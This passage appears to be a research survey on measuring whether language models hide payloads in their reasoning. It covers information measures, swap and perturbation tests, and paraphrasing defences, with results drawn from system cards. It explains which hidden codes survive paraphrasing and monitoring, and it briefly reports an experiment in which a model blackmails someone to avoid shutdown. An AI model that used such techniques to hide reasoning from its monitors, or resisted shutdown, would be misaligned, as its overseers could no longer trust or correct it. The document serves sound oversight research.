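Leaving out the prompt can also make the estimate too low. A one-time pad combines a payload with a random key of the same length. For each bit of the payload, the ciphertext is 0 if the payload and key bits match and 1 if they differ. Without the key, every payload remains exactly as likely as before, so the ciphertext C carries no information about Y. With the key K, the ciphertext determines the payload completely:

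I(Y;C) = 0, but I(Y;C|K) = H(Y).

If the prompt contains the key, an auditor who doesn't condition on the prompt will find nothing.

Now suppose the message contains both the ciphertext and the key for an 8-bit payload. The message carries all 8 bits of the payload, but a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each message bit still can't do better than guessing. Each message bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the payload, and a weighted sum can't express whether two bits match.

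Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that takes the reader into account. They begin with a class V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all versions of a particular language model. A predictor f assigns probabilities to the payload, either from the message or from an empty input, written ∅. The remaining uncertainty in each case is that of the best predictor in the class:

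H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y),

H_V(Y|∅) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y).

The predictive V-information from the message to the payload is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

The predictor class V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so a message can't make the best prediction worse. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. For the message that contains the ciphertext and the key, V-information is 0 bits if V consists of linear classifiers and 8 bits if V also includes predictors that can compare pairs of bits.

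Computation can increase V-information but not mutual information. If a program compares the key and the ciphertext and writes out the result, a linear classifier can read all 8 bits from that output. Xu and colleagues give the example of public-key encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plaintext from the encrypted text, so both contain the same information, but an ordinary reader can use only the plaintext. V-information also depends on direction, since some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse.

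Giving a monitor more time to reason, or preprocessing the text with a program, may reveal a payload that seemed absent before, even though the message hasn't changed. A figure for usable information should therefore always come with a description of the reader: the model, its training, and how long it may reason.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. If H(Y) is known, the lower bound of 0.8 bits from the earlier example also estimates the V-information for the class of decoder that the experimenter trained. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple enough classes, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, even if the mutual information is large. Language models are not simple in this sense, and training may not find the best predictor, so the estimate is usually too low.

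The same measure can show how much of a text's usable information lies outside a particular feature. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (*Data Checklist*, 2024) applied it to tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full tweets held 0.65 bits of usable information about the labels, and a list of offensive words alone held 0.56. Whether the remaining 0.09 bits matter depends on the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 bits as possible estimation error, but also consider a limit of 0.1 reasonable for showing that no single feature dominates. An auditor could run the same test with the visible meaning instead of the offensive words, and use shuffled data to choose a tolerance. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues extend V-information from predictions to scores on a task.

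### Finding the messages that carry the payload

A low average can hide a few messages that carry a lot. Pointwise V-information gives a figure for each message:

PVI(z→y) = log₂ g′[z](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is the best predictor with the message and g the best without it. Suppose that there are 16 equally likely payloads, so g gives each a probability of 1/16. If g′ gives the correct payload a probability of 1/2 after reading a message, that message scores 3 bits. If g′ gives it only 1/100, the message scores −2.6 bits, because it misled the reader. The average over all messages is the V-information.

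An auditor can use the scores to find messages that deserve a closer look. But some scores will be high by chance, so any pattern the auditor finds in the high-scoring messages needs testing on new ones. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, add that the average score for one group of messages isn't that group's V-information, because the predictors were trained on a wider set.

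Frey and Ethayarajh used these scores to test whether sellers' descriptions on the online marketplace Etsy had become more informative to AI systems. From more than six million listings, they compared those written before and after the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product. For each period, they separately fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to predict these decisions with and without the listing. They then scored listings that the fine-tuned models hadn't seen.

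After ChatGPT's release, the usable information about the AI's decisions rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. Frey and Ethayarajh found the rise with several prompts and model families but not in a comparison set of regulated texts, and the spread of AI-assisted writing didn't explain it. In a study with people, they found little or no change in the information that human readers could use. The listings had changed in a way that mattered to AI readers but was nearly invisible to human ones, as a code would be. But there may have been no hidden message, since sellers could produce the same effect by copying successful listings.

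## Altering the message to see whether the answer changes

To find out whether tokens are load-bearing, an experimenter has to run a perturbation test, which means changing the tokens and seeing what happens to the answer. A decoder can show that a message contains the payload, and an information estimate can show how much of it a given reader could use, but neither shows that the receiver uses it.

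### From deleting the message to swapping a code word

Suppose a model records each state of the coin as "R" for heads or "L" for tails, and then names the final side. An experimenter can alter the record in several ways, listed from crude to precise.

| Alteration | Expected result if the model uses the record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | Accuracy falls to the no-message baseline | The model can no longer compute while writing |
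| Cut it off halfway and ask for the answer | Accuracy falls if the model can't finish the steps in its head | The same loss, over fewer tokens |
| Shuffle the letters | Accuracy falls if their order matters | The text looks strange |
| Replace the letters with random tokens | Accuracy falls towards chance | The text looks very strange |
| Swap one letter for the other | The answer changes to the opposite side | Little, if the swap is plausible |

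For every alteration except the swap, the only prediction is a lower score, which can have many causes. The cruder tests can also miss some codes. In one of the loan codes that Anwar and colleagues planted, the choice between "employment" and "job" encoded the nationality, and shuffling the words would leave that choice intact.

A swap keeps the length, layout and vocabulary of the record and predicts a particular wrong answer. On the coin task, a confused model would guess and be right half the time, but a model that followed a wrong letter would almost never be right. A score far *below* chance is therefore much stronger evidence than a score at chance. In the shell game with five cups, the experimenter can replay the remaining moves from the altered position to find the one wrong answer that the record now implies. A guessing model would give that answer about one time in five. A suitable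 score is

swap effect = P(implied answer | altered message) − P(implied answer | original message).

The second term allows for models that would have made the same mistake anyway.

The altered value also has to be one the model could have written. In the shell game, the first value is always 1, so any other first value would be impossible. From position 1 the ball can go to 2 or 0, and replacing one with the other produces a record that looks wrong only to someone who has followed the instructions.

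An experimenter can also swap the whole message. Schulz and colleagues describe placing a model's finished answer under a different hidden question and asking only for the final state, but they report results only for changing single values. Every word of the swapped message would be the model's own. Schulz and colleagues suggest checking whether accuracy on the new question is low, but counting how often the model gives the answer to the old question would be more informative.

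### The forced letter in the coin task

Skaf and colleagues tested their trained model on 320 prompts by writing the start of its reasoning and letting it continue, a technique called prefilling.

| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |

The neutral opening didn't lower accuracy, so prefilling alone doesn't explain the drop. But every prompt had the same forced letter, so the letter was sometimes correct. If the starting side and the first flip are random, "R" is correct half the time. A model that relied on it completely would answer those prompts correctly and the others wrongly, because a mistake in the first state reverses every later one, so its accuracy would be 50%.

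The observed accuracy is slightly higher, and a simple mixture model can turn the difference into an estimate. Suppose the model accepts the forced letter in a share r of its replies, and otherwise ignores it and does as well as usual:

accuracy = 0.50r + 0.98(1 − r).

This gives r = 0.875 for "R" and 0.896 for "L", or about 88% overall. With 320 prompts, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 56% runs from about 51% to 61%, so the estimate for "R" alone could range from 76% to 99%.

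The estimate assumes that each letter was correct in half the prompts, though this isn't needed if both conditions used the same 320 prompts. In that case, one of the two letters is correct for each prompt, so the two accuracies should add up to 100% if the model relies fully on the letter and 196% if it doesn't rely on it at all. They add up to 111%, which again gives an estimate of about 88%. The calculation also assumes that "R" and "L" always mean heads and tails, although the model's sample transcript includes an "S" as well. Finally, it assumes that each reply either follows the letter to the end or ignores it completely.

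The most doubtful assumption is that a forced letter never confuses the model. Confusion leads to guessing, which also gives 50% accuracy, so the mixture model would count confused replies as reliance. Splitting the results by whether the forced letter was correct would distinguish the two. With 88% reliance, accuracy should be about 98% for correct letters and 13% for wrong ones, whereas confusion in 88% of replies would give about 56% for both. Skaf and colleagues don't report this split, but they read the replies and found that the model continued from the forced letter as if it were part of its own working, which makes reliance the better explanation.

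### Changing one value in a longer record

The first letter is the easiest for a model to check because it is only one step from the starting side given in the prompt. Schulz and colleagues took a nine-step record that the model had written, replaced one value with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They did this 20 times for each of the nine positions and compared the results with 20 continuations of unaltered records.

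Consider a running total with three possible states, 0 to 2. If the true total is 0, the experimenter changes it to 1. If the next number to add is 2, the model can then do one of three things:

- It writes 0, the total of 1 and 2 when counting restarts after 2. The model has **carried the error forward**, which is direct evidence that it read the altered value and calculated from it.
- It writes 2, the true next value. The model has **recomputed** the total from another source. This doesn't show that it ignores the record when nobody has tampered with it.
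- It writes 1, which fits neither record. The model has **lost the thread**. The alteration disturbed it, but as with random tokens, the disturbance is weak evidence that the model was using the value's meaning.

In the Qwen model that had learned this running total, the effect of altering a value depended on its position. When the altered value was the first, second, third or fourth, 2.5%, 8%, 19% and 45% of the later values followed the error, respectively. From the fifth position on, 80% to 95% did. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the model can recompute about three or four steps internally and depends on its record beyond that.

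A model could also recover by going back to the last correct value in the record and adding two numbers, but that would be equally easy at every position, and recovery became much rarer later in the record. An experimenter could rule this out by adding one to every value in the record. Each step would then agree with the one before, and only the prompt would contradict the record.

Results from other models were less clear-cut. The table below shows shares of all values after the altered one, and the "neither" column is the remainder after subtracting the two reported shares.

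| Model and task | Follows the error | Returns to the true values | Neither | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, running total | 53% | 24% | 23% | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Nemotron-3-Super, running total | 28% | 43% | 29% | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 52% | 20% | 28% | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 39% | 18% | 43% | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 32% | 31% | 37% | 20 / 20 / 60 |

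A model that has lost track of the running total will sometimes match one of the records by luck, which makes the first two columns too high. With three states, evenly spread guesses would put a third in each column. If Nemotron-3-Super's 29% in the "neither" column is a third of its guesses, about 87% of its values were guesses. It then really recomputed only roughly 14% of its values and never followed the error. With the same correction, Inkling-Small really followed the error in about 30% of its values and recomputed almost none. The correction is rough, because real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, but it suggests that the alteration often made both models lose track of the total.

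These averages may also understate how much the models rely on later values. The number of values after an error falls from eight for the first position to one for the eighth. If every later value counts equally, errors in the first three positions, where recomputing is easiest, account for 21 of the 36 values.

Parity has only two states, so a model's values don't reveal whether it has lost track and is guessing. In two models trained by reinforcement learning on the knapsack version, 84% and 71% of later values were consistent with the error, wherever it was. The 84% could mean that the model recomputed the other 16%, or that it followed the error 68% of the time and guessed the rest, with half the guesses agreeing with the error by chance. Either way, the values agreed with the error more often than chance would predict.

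Schulz and colleagues call their evidence good but not conclusive. They caution that an altered record is unlike what the model normally writes, so the test shows only which source determines the answer when the record and the internal calculation disagree.

### When the answer stays the same

A model may use a message and still give the same answer after someone alters it. Early tests made little allowance for this. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they had a second model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model write the rest.

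The result of each test is an area over a curve, roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points of intervention. For algebra problems, the area was 0.44 after cutting the reasoning short and 0.52 after adding a mistake, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 for easy school science questions. The area was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the areas were the second largest, at 0.26 and 0.31.

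Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had chosen it before reasoning. But a model that corrects the mistake will also keep its answer. Their score also counted any change of answer, whether or not it followed from the mistake. In one example, the inserted mistake made the result 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. If they had counted only switches to the specific answer the mistake implied, the experiment would have been a swap test.

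Models now commonly correct mistakes inserted into the reasoning they are given. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem, with or without a false calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one percentage point higher with the mistake than without it, but the mistake lowered accuracy from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B.

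The models handled the mistake in different ways. GPT-4o-mini was given 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a false figure and corrected it. Mistral Large used the correct figure without mentioning the false one. An experimenter who looked only at final answers could not tell whether a model had corrected the mistake or ignored the text. A model can also easily spot a mistake such as 40 − 7 = 89 without knowing the problem, but it has to redo the calculation to discover a wrong but valid code word.

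Removing a statement has a similar weakness, because the model may write it again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They removed one sentence from the reasoning, let the model continue, and removed the idea again whenever it came back. The sentence's resilience is the number of removals needed before the idea stops coming back. They then measured how much the final decision changed once the idea was absent.

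Removing each sentence only once made all types of sentence look about equally important. When Macar and colleagues kept the ideas out altogether, plans for blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and took only one to four attempts to remove. With a code, the similar risk is that the model writes the same payload elsewhere in the message. If both a letter and the choice of an adjective encode a state, altering only one of them may leave the answer unchanged.

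The effect also depends on where the replacement text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand, by other models or even by the same model in another context mostly had effects close to zero. The effects were much larger when the model generated the replacement at that point, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the sentences from elsewhere had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of those the model generated in place.

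An experimenter could apply this approach to a code by sampling the first line of the record many times and keeping the replies in which the model wrote the wrong letter on its own. If this happens 2% of the time, collecting 100 wrong letters takes about 5,000 samples. The wrong letters may come mostly from difficult prompts, so the best comparison is with correct letters from the same prompts.

### When the layout matters more than the content

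Other alterations change the answer in ways that have little to do with the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this happens easily when a worked solution ends in a line giving the answer. Garcia put errors into the first, middle or last third of such solutions to school mathematics problems and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Errors in the first or middle third had no effect, but errors in the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%.

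The errors in the last third also changed the number in the answer line, so the 76-point drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model depends on the final steps of the calculation. When Garcia removed only that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

Garcia then combined correct and wrong working with correct and wrong answer lines. The table gives the same model's accuracy.

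| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong working | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered much more than the working. Correct working gave some protection, but the model still repeated the wrong line's answer 56% of the time. The effect was weaker in larger models. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed a wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) did so 1% of the time. Garcia also found that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early while the models were writing, so the result concerns how they read a finished text.

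The last state in a code is often the answer. In the coin task, a model that only copies the last letter will fail when someone swaps that letter, even if it never used the record to calculate. Skaf and colleagues altered the first letter, and Schulz and colleagues scored the values that came after the altered one, so copying the last value can't by itself explain either result.

Garcia recommends measuring accuracy with the question alone, noting where the text states the answer, and altering every position instead of a chosen few. Even a seemingly neutral replacement needs checking. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Phi-3-mini reversed the sign of 58 out of 100 answers. Putting errors into the last third of the text then raised its accuracy from 41% to 53%, apparently because the errors disrupted the misleading sentence.

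*Fragile Thoughts* reports that changing the units partway through a solution, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points even in the largest models, although the mathematics remained valid. Accuracy can therefore drop even when an alteration preserves the information.

Conversely, drastic changes to the text can leave accuracy largely intact. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave models finished reasoning for multiple-choice questions and scrambled it to different degrees. These are the results for one configuration.

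| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Original text | 84.2% |

Shuffling the words preserved more than half of the benefit, and shuffling the sentences hardly reduced it. Encyclopaedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the models were using something specific to the reasoning. Wang and Wei attribute most of the benefit to the words and to which words stand close together. An experimenter who shuffled only the sentences might wrongly conclude that the models ignored the text. For open-ended mathematics, the models sometimes needed slightly longer blocks. Shuffling would presumably destroy a code that records a value in the order of sentences.

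Removing explicit statements of the answer made little or no difference in Wang and Wei's tests. This is compatible with Garcia's results, where the small Qwen model also stayed at 96% when its answer line was missing but went wrong when the line was false. Deleting a line and swapping it can give different results because deletion tests whether the model can answer without the line, while a swap tests whether the model follows the line when it is there.

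### Corrupting the text before training

The tests so far alter what a trained model reads. An experimenter can also corrupt the reasoning in the training data to test whether a model needs meaningful reasoning to learn the task.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps of a standard search algorithm called A\*, and a correct path. For some models, they swapped the search steps between mazes, so the steps were unrelated to the maze. A program checked whether each trained model's steps were valid for the maze it was solving.

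| Training data | Correct paths | Valid search steps, when the path was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct search steps and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped search steps and paths | 83.3% | 0% |

On a different type of maze, the model trained on swapped steps reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct steps. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the mazes in the table to 99.5% for the model trained on swapped steps and 89.6% for the one trained on correct steps. *Position* (2025) cites these experiments as a reason not to treat such text as a record of thinking.

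In a learned code, a large gain from writing a message doesn't show that the message means what it appears to mean. But the results don't show that the trained models ignored their search steps, because the program checked whether the steps were valid, not whether the models used them. The models trained on swapped steps might have calculated internally while writing, or their steps might have held information that the A\* checker couldn't detect. Swapping steps between mazes after training would help to decide between these explanations.

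When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the steps in part of a smaller training set, accuracy fell, but as they swapped more, it rose again until it matched or exceeded the original level. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. An experimenter who corrupted only part of the data might see accuracy drop and wrongly conclude that the model relied on the content.

### Signalling and listening between two agents

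When the sender and receiver are different models, a message can match what the sender does even if the receiver ignores it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, from *positive listening*, where the message changes how the receiver behaves. Decoding tests measure only signalling, so testing for listening requires an intervention, such as altering the message.

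Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games. In each round, both agents saw a new random table of rewards, exchanged messages and chose an action at the same time. They measured signalling as the mutual information, in nats, between an agent's message and its own next action. In one condition, they replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so no information could get through.

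| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver sees random messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents signalled just as much when nobody could receive their messages, because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. Choosing good actions required those layers to separate situations that called for different actions. The messages therefore differed between those situations too, even without training of the message output. Language models also use the same layers for everything they write, so a correlation between a model's wording and its later action could arise in a similar way.

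To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues calculated the *causal influence of communication*. In each game they tried every possible message m and recorded how likely the receiver was to choose each action a:

p(a,m) = π_S(m | o_S) × π_R(a | o_R, m).

Here π_S is the probability that the sender sends m after observing o_S, and π_R is the probability that the receiver chooses a after observing o_R and receiving m. The causal influence is the mutual information between message and action, calculated within each game and then averaged:

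CIC = average over games of Σ p(a,m) ln( p(a,m) / (p(a) p(m)) ).

By this definition, a message that has no effect should score 0. The published scores have a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of messages, so they need adjusting before comparison with other work. With two actions and four messages, the floor is 1.386 and the average score was 1.408, an excess of 0.022 nats. With eight actions, there was no measurable excess. The score was within 2% of the floor in 89% of the smallest games and almost all of the largest, so the messages had little effect on the receivers.

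The influence must be calculated within each game. In the coin task, a forced "R" on the first flip leads to heads on some prompts and tails on others, depending on the later flips. Averaged over all prompts, the letter carries no information about the final answer, even if it completely determines the answer to each prompt. Lowe and colleagues criticise an earlier measure of listening for this reason.

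The formula can miss the receiver's reliance on the message when the sender is very consistent. If the prompt makes a sender write "R" every time, p(m) is 1 for "R" and 0 for "L", and the causal influence is 0 even if the receiver would follow either letter. For learned codes, it is better to weight the possible messages equally. This would give an influence of about 0.64 bits on each prompt with the 88% reliance estimated for the coin task, and 0 if the forced letters only caused confusion.

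Long messages have too many possible alternatives to test them all, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few from the sender, which also keeps them realistic. Their formal definition of positive listening requires only that some message changes the receiver's behaviour compared with an empty one. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this requirement weak and adds a stricter version. A receiver could meet the original definition by reacting to the presence of a message while ignoring its content. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) likewise treats high causal influence, rather than signalling alone, as the evidence that agents communicate.

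Removing the channel after training is a poor substitute for these tests, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a separate pair of agents without communication and comparing the rewards. Their scrambled condition allows a similar comparison, since those agents also received messages throughout training. In the smallest games, agents earned an average reward of 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

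## Rewriting the message and checking what survives

A swap test requires the experimenter to know which token to change and what the model could have written instead. When nobody knows where a code might be, another model, called the paraphraser, can rewrite the whole message. It keeps the meaning but changes the wording and layout, so a code that depends on either should disappear. If the experimenter knows the payload, they can then check whether a decoder still recovers it. Otherwise, they can check whether the receiver does its task as well with the new text as with the old.

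Lanham and colleagues found that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning made little difference to its accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt used early results like this one to argue that the models of 2023 were probably not using codes. Their argument assumes that paraphrasing removes any code and leaves everything else the model needs. Later experiments found exceptions to both assumptions.

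### How many bits survive

Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against codes they built themselves, because training a model to invent a strong code takes a lot of computation and could miss codes that later models will find. Their encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models as often as needed. If these programs hide information at least as well as a trained model could, then a model could get no more bits past paraphrasing than the programs did. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for advanced models, which might exploit irregularities of language that human designers don't know about.

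The researchers tested six encoding schemes. Two came from watermarking and slightly changed the probabilities of a model's word choices. The other four relied on instructions to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo did the paraphrasing, so the paraphraser was weaker than the encoder in most tests. The researchers chose this deliberately, because a paraphraser that can read a code may also preserve it.

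Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them delivered fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the two schemes that did the most harm to the answers delivered more than 1 bit.

Paraphrasing also made answers worse when there was no hidden message to remove. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score was the share of comparisons that the answer won. Paraphrasing ordinary answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 reduced the score by 8% on general requests. The loss was very small on mathematics questions, but Roger and Greenblatt had the judge rate only how good the working looked and ignore whether the final answer was right, so paraphrasing could still have damaged the calculations.

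One version of the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it. It could answer the question again instead of paraphrasing, which would remove any code but also discard the stronger model's work. To check for this on the mathematics questions, Roger and Greenblatt compared the paraphrases with GPT-4's final answer alone, and with new reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with or without that answer as a hint. The paraphrases beat all of these and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo.

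With a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte, 20 kilobytes of reasoning could still carry up to 60 bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of thought. The model then continues from the rewritten text, so each part can pass only a few hidden bits to the next.

A payload can also get through because the paraphraser takes it for content. For example, a paraphraser that meets an unfamiliar acronym can't tell whether it is real, so it may keep it. Suppose a message carries n bits, and the decoder and the paraphraser each notice the payload a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The payload gets through when the decoder notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly

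C ≈ nq(1 − q).

With 30 bits and q = 0.9, this is still 2.7 bits per answer. With q = 0.5 it is 7.5.

Penalising suspicious answers helps against crude schemes of this kind. GPT-3.5-Turbo caught the invented acronyms when it rated how suspicious each answer looked. But Roger and Greenblatt then let the encoder run the same test on its own answers and replace any that failed with harmless ones. The improved scheme got an average of 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser with no suspicion penalty.

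Other payloads may survive because the paraphraser can't write a good alternative. If a model chooses an unusual example to illustrate an abstract idea, a weaker paraphraser may not think of another. In computer code, the order of two steps could carry a bit, and the paraphraser may not know whether it can safely reverse them.

### Training new models on the paraphrased reasoning

A real model has no known payload to decode, so the experimenter has to measure performance instead. The most direct method is to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it and let the model continue from the new version. But unfamiliar text can also lower the performance of a model that uses no hidden code. In an exploratory test in 2025, Roger asked a Claude model to put its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 7%.

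Roger's main experiment avoided this problem by training new models on the text. The method, often called paraphrase-and-distil, has four steps:

1. Collect reasoning from the model after reinforcement learning, and keep the examples that led to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase each example.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Fine-tune one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
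4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy.

If the original reasoning depends on a code that paraphrasing destroys, only the copy trained on the original can learn that code, so it should do better than the copy trained on the paraphrase. If the two copies do equally well, either the code was not needed or there was none.

Roger took 10,000 correct mathematics solutions from an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Two copies of a model, one trained on the original solutions and the other on the paraphrases, were almost equally accurate on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Copies trained on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough, and the model needed meaningful reasoning to do well on these problems.

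A paraphraser that always replaces one code word with the same substitute leaves the code intact, and the new model can learn the substitute. To make this less likely, Roger told the paraphraser to follow a standard style and sampled its output with some randomness. He also discarded about 10% of the examples because the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original.

A cruder alternative is to delete words at random. In a test on a weaker base model, deleting 5% of the words slightly reduced accuracy and deleting 20% reduced it much more. The deletions may have broken a fragile code, or they may have made the text harder for the new model to imitate. Accuracy fell about as much for the originals as for the paraphrases, which suggests that a broken code was not the main reason.

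To estimate how much a code could have contributed, the experimenter also needs to know how much of it the paraphraser destroyed:

contribution of the code ≈ accuracy gap / share of the code removed.

Roger thought that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and reasoning, and so multiplied the gap by five to get a limit of about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so a code would account for only a small part of the benefit. Roger said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning.

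The limit is uncertain, mainly because the 20% figure is a judgement based on reading the paraphrases, not a measurement. Each accuracy figure also had a standard error of about 1 point. If the two errors are independent, the true gap could be as large as 4 points, and multiplying by five would give a limit of about 20 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both copies answered the same questions.

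Anthropic has since reported the test in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 already included a section on ruling out encoded content. For the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase 11,000 mathematics transcripts, using a new prompt that made it repeat fewer long passages from the originals. The two copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematical tasks.

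AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and each copy answered every question 16 times. With 480 answers per copy, chance could easily produce a gap of a few points, or hide one. Because the test was resource-intensive, Anthropic also ran it on a version from before the end of training. Anthropic argues that this is acceptable because a code would probably emerge gradually, and most of the reinforcement learning had already taken place.

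Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with 9,000 transcripts, the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark. The scores were again very similar. Anthropic warns in the card that even if the reasoning contains no hidden code, the model may not put everything that matters for monitoring into words.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview all come from mathematics, and the tests of the last two models left out transcripts with tool use. The results are good evidence that these models don't need a code in their wording to do mathematics, but much weaker evidence about whether a model might hide a plan during a long task with tools.

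Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lists no section on encoded content in its table of contents. It instead reports how well the model can control its reasoning when asked to, and how often the reasoning mentions a known route to the solution. The second measure was similar for other recent Claude models. But the card describes the reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before, with more jargon, which makes the paraphrase test more relevant.

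### Codes that survive and content that doesn't

Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing does what the method requires. They used the six one-bit codes they had planted in loan summaries, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. Before paraphrasing, their decoder read all six perfectly, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

They gave the paraphraser, Qwen3-30B-A3B, two prompts. The mild prompt was Roger's, adapted from mathematics to ordinary text, and told the model to keep all details. The strong prompt told it to preserve the meaning but disrupt every possible channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows decoding accuracy on 1,000 new summaries per code, averaged over three training runs.

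| Where the code is | After mild paraphrasing | After strong paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, code 1 | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, code 2 | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, code 1 | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, code 2 | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, code 1 | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, code 2 | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes. The strong one disrupted all four codes in the formatting and wording but hardly affected the two in the meaning. A better paraphraser wouldn't remove those two either, because it has to preserve the meaning that carries their signal.

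These results don't conflict with Roger and Greenblatt's limit of about 2 bits per answer, since each summary carried only one bit.

The 38% figure is odd because it is well below chance. The decoder had learned the code from the original summaries, and strong paraphrasing may have replaced words in a regular way that led it to the wrong answer. If so, the new text still carries some information about the payload. An experimenter can check by training a new decoder on the paraphrases. Otherwise, low accuracy may mean only that the old decoder no longer works. This check is especially important for paraphrase-and-distil because the new model could learn an altered code from the paraphrased text.

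The strong paraphraser removed more of the hidden information because it changed more of the text, and between 68% and 84% of the two-word sequences in its summaries were new. Anwar and colleagues had a language model check 100 pairs of original and paraphrased summaries for each code for changes to the facts. It found damaged content in 3% of the mild paraphrases and 16% of the strong ones, rising to 24% of the strong ones for one of the wording codes. The same base model had written the paraphrases, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

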